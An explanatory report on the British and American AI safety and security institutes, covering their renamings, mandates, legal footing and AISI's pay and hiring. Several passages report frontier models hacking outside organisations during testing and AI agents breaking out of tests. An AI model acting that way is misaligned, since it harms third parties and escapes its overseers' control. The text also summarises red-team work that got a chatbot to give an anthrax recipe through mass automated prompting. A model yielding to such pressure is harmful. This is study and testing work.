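# Government AI safety taskforces and institutes: staffing, mandates and outputs

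## What are government AI safety taskforces and institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI systems and report their findings to ministers and officials. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The institutes are small by government standards. The British one, among the largest in the world, has roughly 100 employees. The British and American bodies have also been renamed repeatedly, with seven names between them in under four years.

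Governments set up AI safety taskforces and institutes because they knew much less about advanced AI than the companies building it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. These firms could build the most advanced models, examine them from the inside and decide whether they were safe to sell, while the British government could do almost none of this. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whom Sunak chose to lead the first British unit, wrote in its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), that the science department employed about 1,500 civil servants that June but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Without its own experts, a government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen has to ask the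 firm selling it.

Hogarth and Sunak have both said that companies should not mark their own homework. This argument applies even to honest companies if they have a stake in the result or miss problems. There is now some evidence that they miss problems. The Indian Express reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, although the big developers have their own safety teams.

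### The working vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the class changes with every important release. In 2023, the British government initially used the broader term "foundation model", which covers any general-purpose system trained on massive amounts of data. It switched to "frontier" that September because it was most worried about the risks of the newest systems.

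An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions put to many models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the American institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. The benchmark also tested safeguards, and the models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to widely circulated tests.

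A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The Times reporters watched AISI's red team get a chatbot to produce a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually complied after the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault.

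*Pre-release access* is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it, when faults are easier to fix. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American institute, covers the institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. By May 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

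It is less clear how much else the testers can see. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while the Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be true if they refer to different companies or kinds of information, but an outsider cannot tell.

A *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that a government gives a body by law, executive order or ministerial decision. A *deliverable* is an identifiable product of the body's work, such as a test report, a standard, a briefing or a piece of software. DualChem is one example, and Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, is another. A government can write a mandate quickly, but deliverables require staff, so comparing the two is a reasonable first check on any of these bodies.

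### Four kinds of body

Names are a poor guide here, because governments have used "taskforce", "institute" and "center" for organisations that do quite different jobs.

A **technical institute** employs people who run tests themselves. AISI and its American counterpart are examples, as was Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, despite its name.

A **regulator** can make rules that bind companies. The Associated Press used cars to show the contrast in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The US road-safety agency crashes vehicles with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. AISI can run the equivalent of a crash test, but it has no regulatory power, and a company that dislikes the result may release its model anyway. The US position on AI is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial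 Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 aims to expand voluntary oversight of the most advanced models but does not introduce formal licensing.

A **coordinating taskforce** gathers senior officials to align their departments' work. President Trump created one, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the vice president and the defense secretary are members. It has 120 days to send the president a report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials of that rank can commit a department to a policy, but they aren't expected to test models themselves.

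An **advisory panel** is a group of experts who meet occasionally to give opinions. Hogarth's unit set one up in 2023. Its members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the United States, Trump has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks.

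These differences matter when judging how effective a body is. A technical institute cannot do its job without engineers, while an advisory panel may not need any to do what its government wants.

### Names and dates

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
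| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The British government committed money to its taskforce in April 2023, named Hogarth as chair on 18 June and renamed the unit on 7 September. Sunak announced the permanent institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The US institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and was renamed on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The two governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. How far the institutes' work also changed depends on their mandates.

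The American center's third name comes from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the full new title but no date for the change. Reuters was already using the title on 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so the new term does not by itself widen the center's field of work. The center's assessment of a Chinese model released in June 2026 still carries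 the older abbreviation, CAISI.

### The Vaccine Taskforce model

The UK government's June 2023 announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised a unit modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, with "the same agility and delegated authority". The Vaccine Taskforce had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, and ministers wanted to borrow from it because of its reputation.

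The UK's Vaccine Taskforce began in April 2020 because the government feared that the civil service lacked the knowledge to secure vaccines quickly, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). In May ministers asked Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, to take over as chair, an unpaid job. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) lists the conditions she set: a clear mandate with a direct line to the prime minister, rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and sign-off on all communications. Her letter of appointment largely granted them.

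The chair, Bingham, could not spend the money herself, although the term "delegated authority" suggests she could. In oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she explained that her steering group only made recommendations. She had wanted a dedicated budget because she understood that getting money approved meant going round endless departments, being refused by the Treasury and starting again. Ministers still took the large decisions and officials the smaller ones, but the government sped up approval. The Treasury raised the amount the business department could approve on its own from £70 million to £150 million per investment. Proposals above that limit went to a new panel of four ministers, who could decide on them together. The department's investment committee cut its part of the process from four weeks to between seven and nine days, though every proposal still needed a full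 business case.

The staffing was also a hybrid. By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, some 80 of them from outside the civil service. Bingham appointed the industry experts, while Nick Elliott, the taskforce's director general, built the Whitehall team and ensured that everything was legally and procedurally correct. Some of the experts came through introductions from industry advisers, and Bingham's deputy, Clive Dix, got in touch and volunteered. Bingham had a direct line to the prime minister but said she did not have much interaction with him. The line was probably valuable because the rest of Whitehall knew about it. By 8 December the government had contracts with five companies for 267 million doses.

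Much of this carried over to the AI taskforce in 2023. Hogarth came from outside government and reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the unit had an initial £100 million. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became director and led the civil service team, much as Elliott had. The delegated authority announced in June seems to have given the unit less freedom over spending than the original taskforce had. According to a background note to its first progress report, the unit "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", with the same Treasury controls as any other departmental spending.

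The two taskforces also had to produce different things. Bingham's team bought vaccines from companies, and anybody could count the doses. Each of her seven goals had a page of measurable targets. An AI institute has to produce knowledge, so it needs people who can do the same work as the companies' own researchers. It also needs them for years, whereas the vaccine team could use volunteers and short placements in an emergency.

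### The staffing problem

Such people are scarce, and the companies pay them extremely well. Hogarth called them some of the hardest people in the world to hire. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The Indian Express reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Governments normally recruit slowly and on fixed pay scales, so in practice an institute needs both some exceptions from the usual rules and some candidates who will accept a large loss of income for a few years.

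CAISI shows how fragile the arrangement can be. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reported that by November the center had no permanent leader, had lost other staff, and had stopped publishing its research.

Outsiders may not notice when an institute lacks testers. Ministers can launch an institute, rename it, send its director to a summit and publish principles in its name without employing anyone who can test a model. An institute that announces little may still be active. AISI, for example, keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Citizens and funders therefore cannot tell from the number of announcements whether an institute is doing technical work.

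## What are the British and American bodies told to do, and who can change it?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute of its own. British ministers decide what AISI does, and the president and the commerce secretary decide what CAISI does. They have changed the mandates several times since 2023, usually by announcement, so the founding documents no longer describe either body well.

### Britain: three jobs, then one

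The Frontier AI Taskforce had three jobs in 2023: researching the safety of the most advanced models, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capability. These jobs could conflict, because a unit that wants hospitals to adopt AI has a reason to play down bad test results. When Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, the institute kept only the safety work, and policy staff elsewhere in the science department took over the rest.

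The institute began with a fairly broad idea of safety. The government wanted it to test advanced models, do basic research and share what it learned with other governments, companies and academics. Its tests were to cover social harms such as biased outputs, as well as weapons, hacking and the loss of human control over AI.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it shares with the Home Office. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was mostly right, since AISI was already testing whether models could help with weapons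 and hacking, but he had removed bias from its remit. AISI's research also extends beyond weapons and crime, and its website features a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

### Where AISI sits now

AISI's website lists a parent department that no longer exists. When AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November 2026, the page's footer still placed AISI within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham had dissolved that department after becoming prime minister on 20 July and merged much of it with the trade department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

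AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists it as one of three responsibilities that moved there, along with AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* places AISI specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. A September announcement about AISI's leadership, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), fits this account. The website footer is almost certainly out of date.

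The same office houses a new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. It promotes AI in public services and the wider economy, and does not test models. Leung is both AISI's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser. The three jobs of 2023 are therefore in the same office again, this time at the centre of government.

AISI took on new work around the time of the move. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked it to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department to help find ways of containing incidents in which AI agents run out of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* links the request to cases in which frontier models had hacked outside organisations during testing. At the end of November Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international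 standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Parliament had no vote on either addition to the institute's testing work.

### The United States: from safety to competition

American officials have rewritten CAISI's purpose more thoroughly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models. Two days later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. It was meant to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including by evaluating advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because it had been created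 by the commerce secretary rather than by the order.

Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the center's new name and purpose in a statement on 3 June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. He also told it to assess foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* says Lutnick made the center the industry's main government contact for testing and research on frontier AI.

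Much of the testing would have fitted the old mandate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who has done most to put the center into law, says the two versions have had many of the same functions. The purpose of the testing has changed more. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Officials could still examine whether an American model was dangerous as part of "secure deployment", but that is no longer the reason the center exists.

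### The seventeen taskings

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. NIST says more than 25 of these name it directly. CAISI counts seventeen "taskings" for itself, covering security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards.

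Some of this is laboratory work, such as building tests for national security risks and keeping them up to date. Some is closer to consultancy, because other agencies need guidelines for testing the AI systems they use, and officials who build evaluations are to meet at least twice a year to compare methods. CAISI is also to help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies write security standards for AI data centers, and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Testing the Chinese models calls for political and linguistic knowledge that a cyber or biology specialist may not have.

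The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI's taskings would cost several times its budget. IFP's list includes helping to set up a centre where banks and utilities could warn one another about AI-enabled attacks, and working with the intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI projects. IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, so it has a reason to interpret the taskings broadly. But even under a narrower interpretation, CAISI has far more to do than test models.

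The plan uses "should" rather than "shall", as IFP notes. In legal drafting, "shall" creates a duty, while "should" only recommends. CAISI would break no law if it never helped to set up the warning centre, and no court could order it to start. The plan also creates no duty for companies, which can decline to give CAISI a model.

Officials have nevertheless treated the plan as a list of work to do. NIST's presentation lists each of its projects beside the recommendation it addresses. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its industry consortium and changed the group's scope, citing a recommendation in the plan, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. Civil servants have good reasons to follow the president's published wishes whether or not they are binding, but if those wishes change, nothing obliges anyone to finish the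 list.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the largest change to CAISI's position since Lutnick's statement, although it does not mention CAISI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three bodies in charge of a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult NIST, among others.

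The three agencies had 60 days to set up the process and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can fix their defences before attackers have the same model.

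A developer can decline all of this, since the order rules out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned that gaps will open if major developers don't take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It also noted that the order itself does not define a covered model and provides no new money. The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that the government's overall approach is less voluntary than this framework.

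In March 2026, NIST described CAISI as the government's central hub for testing models. CAISI also chaired the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies that included the NSA and CISA. Two months later, an order from Trump put two of the taskforce's members in charge of the cyber tests and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. CAISI formally kept its job, since Lutnick had only ever given it the unclassified evaluations and the order doesn't address biology or chemistry. But the most sensitive cyber results will probably now go to the NSA first.

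There is a reasonable case for keeping the NSA's assessments classified. The agency knows what real attackers do and has staff with the clearances to discuss it, and a public account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as a shift from purely public discussion of AI safety to operational assessment by security agencies. The Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to continue CAISI's open research alongside it, after reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing. Budd (2026) argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings and that its public reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid insecure ones, neither of which is possible with a classified benchmark.

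### What rests on law

The different instruments can be undone by different people, and this is the main thing to know about how secure a mandate is.

| Instrument | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | NIST's general work on AI standards and measurement | Congress |
| Annual appropriations | Most of CAISI's money | Congress, every year |
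| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber tests and the voluntary framework | The president |
| AI Action Plan | CAISI's seventeen taskings | The White House |
| Lutnick's statement | CAISI's name, purpose and role as industry contact | The commerce secretary |
| Agreements with developers | Access to unreleased models | Either side |
| Decisions by British ministers | AISI's purpose, name and department | The prime minister and ministers |

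An executive order is stronger than an action plan because it binds federal agencies, though a later president can easily cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's. Only the measures in the first two rows need a vote in Congress, and neither specifies which models CAISI should test.

Reporting lines are even looser. No law specifies whom CAISI's staff answer to, so the administration can change this without legislation. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a report carried by CNA. By October the White House was planning to bring three of the center's senior officials under them. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

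### The bills

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. He introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would amend the 2020 act to establish a center for "research, development, and evaluation of artificial intelligence systems". The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later but postponed the debate over funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order would not prevent that name, because it covers only official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar.

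The bill has since stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September neither this bill nor the other AI bills the committee approved that summer had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them with other AI measures into one bill that could get a vote in December. If that fails, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will by then control both chambers, given the midterm results described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that a successor would find support, though its sponsors might want a different mission.

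House lawmakers have already changed the mission once. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee* describes a bill the same committee approved in 2024 to establish a center for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of the 2026 bill omits those words. Had the 2024 bill become law, Lutnick could still have changed the center's priorities, but only Congress could have removed safety from its purpose.

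Another bill would create real powers, mainly for the NSA rather than CAISI. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days for a review and could extend it by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying a model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, so CAISI might well have a part in the process.

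Britain has no equivalent of H.R. 9363. By September 2026 the government had still not produced the AI bill Labour had promised, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The main proposal before the Commons was backbencher Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban any AI system capable of seriously damaging national security by neutralising or bypassing human authorities, and would restrict the "precursors" needed to build one, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Backbench bills rarely pass without the government's support.

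Ministers have so far preferred to amend a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords, perhaps by adding a duty to report serious AI incidents. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that the announcement contained no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers. She told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not on the company whose model caused it.

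### Does a testing body need a statute?

Obernolte argues for one because he thinks it unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own agency, and he wants a center with a long-term mission. CAISI's history partly supports him. It outlived the order that led to its creation, so abolition is evidently not automatic, but a commerce secretary could quickly replace its purpose. Researchers deciding whether to leave a company for a government post might reasonably want assurance that the job will be the same in two years.

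Even with a statute, Congress could give the center too little money, and a good director could still leave. Supporters of codification also disagree about what the center should do, and a mistake on that point would be harder to correct in a law than in a press statement. Obernolte values the evaluations because regulators of particular industries could use them. Kratsios, at the same early 2026 hearing, wanted CAISI to focus on standards, which he regards as NIST's real strength. He spoke more warmly of testing in July, when he told Obernolte that the center needed the resources to recruit skilled people for that work, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

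The best argument for leaving the mandate informal is that it can be changed quickly. Few people in 2023 would have drafted a clause about AI agents that break out of a test and hack a third party's servers. When this happened in the summer of 2026, Narayan was able to assign the problem to AISI that October. Obernolte calls the passage of his own bills "a frustratingly slow process". But an informal mandate would also let whoever holds Narayan's office next remove tasks.

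A law could ease the conflict between the two aims by fixing the body's existence, purpose and right of access while leaving officials to choose what to measure. Congress did something like this in 2020, when it required NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and named fairness and bias among the subjects to define. The Action Plan recommends removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from that framework. NIST can rewrite those passages, but it would need a new law to drop the framework or the subjects Congress named.

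AISI's lack of legal power matters most for its access to models. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation again, though ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not compel the White House to let a company hand over a model early, so AISI would still depend partly on American goodwill.

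In November 2026 the Commons business and science committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could order independent checks, pause risky training and block a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had also opposed turning AISI into a regulator. It wanted an independent body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta helped to develop the think tank's report, and their companies would naturally rather deal with scientists than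 inspectors. Still, the separation makes practical sense, because companies now volunteer things to AISI that they might keep from a body with the power to stop a launch.

### A narrow remit or a broad one?

Defenders of the 2025 changes can point to the institutes' small size. A hundred people cannot study bioweapons, hacking, discrimination, unemployment and consumer fraud and do all of it well. Security work also depends on classified knowledge that only governments have, whereas a university can test a hiring tool for bias without it. Other authorities already cover many of the remaining harms. In Britain these include the privacy regulator and Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety.

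Critics reply that someone has to take over the work the institutes drop. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2025 that the government had cut bias from AISI's scope without saying who would deal with it. In its report, the Tony Blair Institute favoured leaving such harms to the existing regulators, but conceded that these regulators often lack the money, expertise and powers to handle AI. The people who bear these harms, such as someone an automated system wrongly turns down for a loan today, may also be much easier to find than the victims of a future bioweapon.

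I find the British narrowing easier to defend than the American one.

Britain dropped bias as a subject, while the American government kept the parts of it that suit its foreign policy. CAISI no longer has a brief to study discrimination by American models, but its projects include measuring "foreign political bias". Testing Chinese models for propaganda is sensible for a government, but it means the 2025 changes were about whose bias matters as well as about concentrating on security.

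Some of the older agenda continues elsewhere in NIST. The renamed consortium has one task group on risks and impacts and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium had about 280 members by May 2026, but FedScoop found that NIST had never published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

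## How does Britain hire AI researchers as civil servants?

Most of AISI's researchers are civil servants, so AISI has to recruit them under civil service rules. Britain keeps them on its ordinary grades and adds a large allowance. The resulting salaries are generous for a government job but much lower than what someone could earn at OpenAI.

### Ordinary civil service pay

A civil servant's pay depends mainly on grade. The grades run from administrative assistant through executive officer, higher executive officer and senior executive officer to Grade 7 and Grade 6, with the senior civil service, whose members run directorates and departments, above them. Each department sets its own pay ranges for the lower grades, within limits set by the centre of government. Rises within a grade are usually small, so a much higher salary requires promotion, which tends to bring more management. This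 is a problem for researchers who are very good at testing chatbots for weaknesses and want to keep doing that work.

Whitehall first had this problem with programmers and data scientists, and responded with a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) jobs that lets departments pay more for scarce technical skills. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) fall outside that framework. *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, says this is because the job requires deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures.

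Under 2018 Treasury guidance, a Treasury minister had to approve new appointments with salaries of £150,000 or more. This rule may be why AISI's published pay scale stops just short of that figure. If the institute needed a minister's approval to hire each senior researcher, it would lose some of them to companies that can make an offer in a week.

### The technical allowance

The September 2026 advert splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance. The last column below applies AISI's employer pension rate, 28.97%, to the base.

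| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

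Everyone at a given level gets the same base salary, so the £10,000 range within Levels 3 to 6 comes entirely from the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 share a base, so the five levels have four bases. These look like the bases of four ordinary civil service grades, from higher executive officer up to Grade 6, although the advert does not name the grades. AISI decides a candidate's level by experience and the scope of the role.

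The "allowance" is salary, not money set aside for a purpose such as equipment or travel. The AI Security Institute says on its *Careers* page that "allowance" is a civil service term, and that staff receive the money in their ordinary paychecks and can spend it however they like.

The allowance does not count towards the employer's pension contribution. At Level 7, it makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 salary, or 48.5%. The employer contributes 28.97% of the £74,605 base, which is £21,613, or about 15% of the full salary. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000. A researcher who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 gains £10,000 in salary but no additional employer pension contribution.

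This split lets AISI pay researchers more without rewriting the department's whole pay structure, because a Level 6 researcher can have the same base salary as a policy official in the same grade. It also saves the government about £20,000 a year in pension costs on each person at the top of the pay scale. Researchers who plan to stay two or three years may not care much about the pension, but those considering a career there probably should.

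AISI's top salary has been £145,000 since at least spring 2025, when it appeared in a job advert. Inflation has reduced its real value since then.

### What the same people could earn elsewhere

There is little evidence on company pay, and the best is a mention in The Indian Express of multimillion-dollar packages. Even $2 million, the least that "multimillion" could mean, is about ten times AISI's pay ceiling. But the people who turned down those offers are the ones companies most wanted, and the gap may be much smaller for a junior engineer at Level 3.

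Salary comparisons also leave out shares, which often make up much of an AI researcher's pay. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, according to the same report. Someone who chose the taskforce over Anthropic in its first year may have given up far more than they could have known.

AISI's salaries compare better with those at other British public-interest employers. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a "distinguished scientist" to work on language models. The salary in the advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, was £96,000 to £115,000, roughly Level 5 at AISI.

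The Turing Institute is a charity, so its advert is some evidence that leaving the civil service would not solve AISI's pay problem. The government has used a similar structure for a newer organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent lab can generally set its own salaries, but it still needs money to pay them, and most of the companies' contribution is computing, model credits and technical support, which cannot directly pay wages.

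### Getting the job

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, civil service jobs must go to the best candidate after a fair and open competition. AISI therefore normally has to advertise a post and assess whoever applies, whereas a company can offer a researcher a job the day after meeting them. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees the rule, allows exceptions for some temporary appointments and for secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed time.

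Candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leadership. The process for the red-team job could include an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. Candidates could also expect to meet non-technical colleagues.

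That advert covered two jobs. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems needed to run the experiments at scale. Staff can switch between the two, and AISI was willing to hire at any rank from junior to principal. It wanted hands-on research with large language models, papers at leading conferences and clean research code, but told applicants that these were examples, not requirements. This is much closer to how an AI company hires than to the usual civil service competition.

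Policy and operations candidates have a lighter process, with a CV, two to four interviews and sometimes a presentation or a take-home task. The AI Security Institute follows civil service requirements in these interviews but does not insist on the STAR format, in which candidates describe a situation, the task, their action and the result. Good candidates from outside government may never have heard of this format, while people who have worked in government know to prepare for it.

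AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor their visas. For non-technical jobs it applies the ordinary civil service rules, so candidates need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or one of a few other qualifications. Xander Davies, who led the misuse red team in May 2026, was a 25-year-old American who had studied at Harvard and chosen London over San Francisco.

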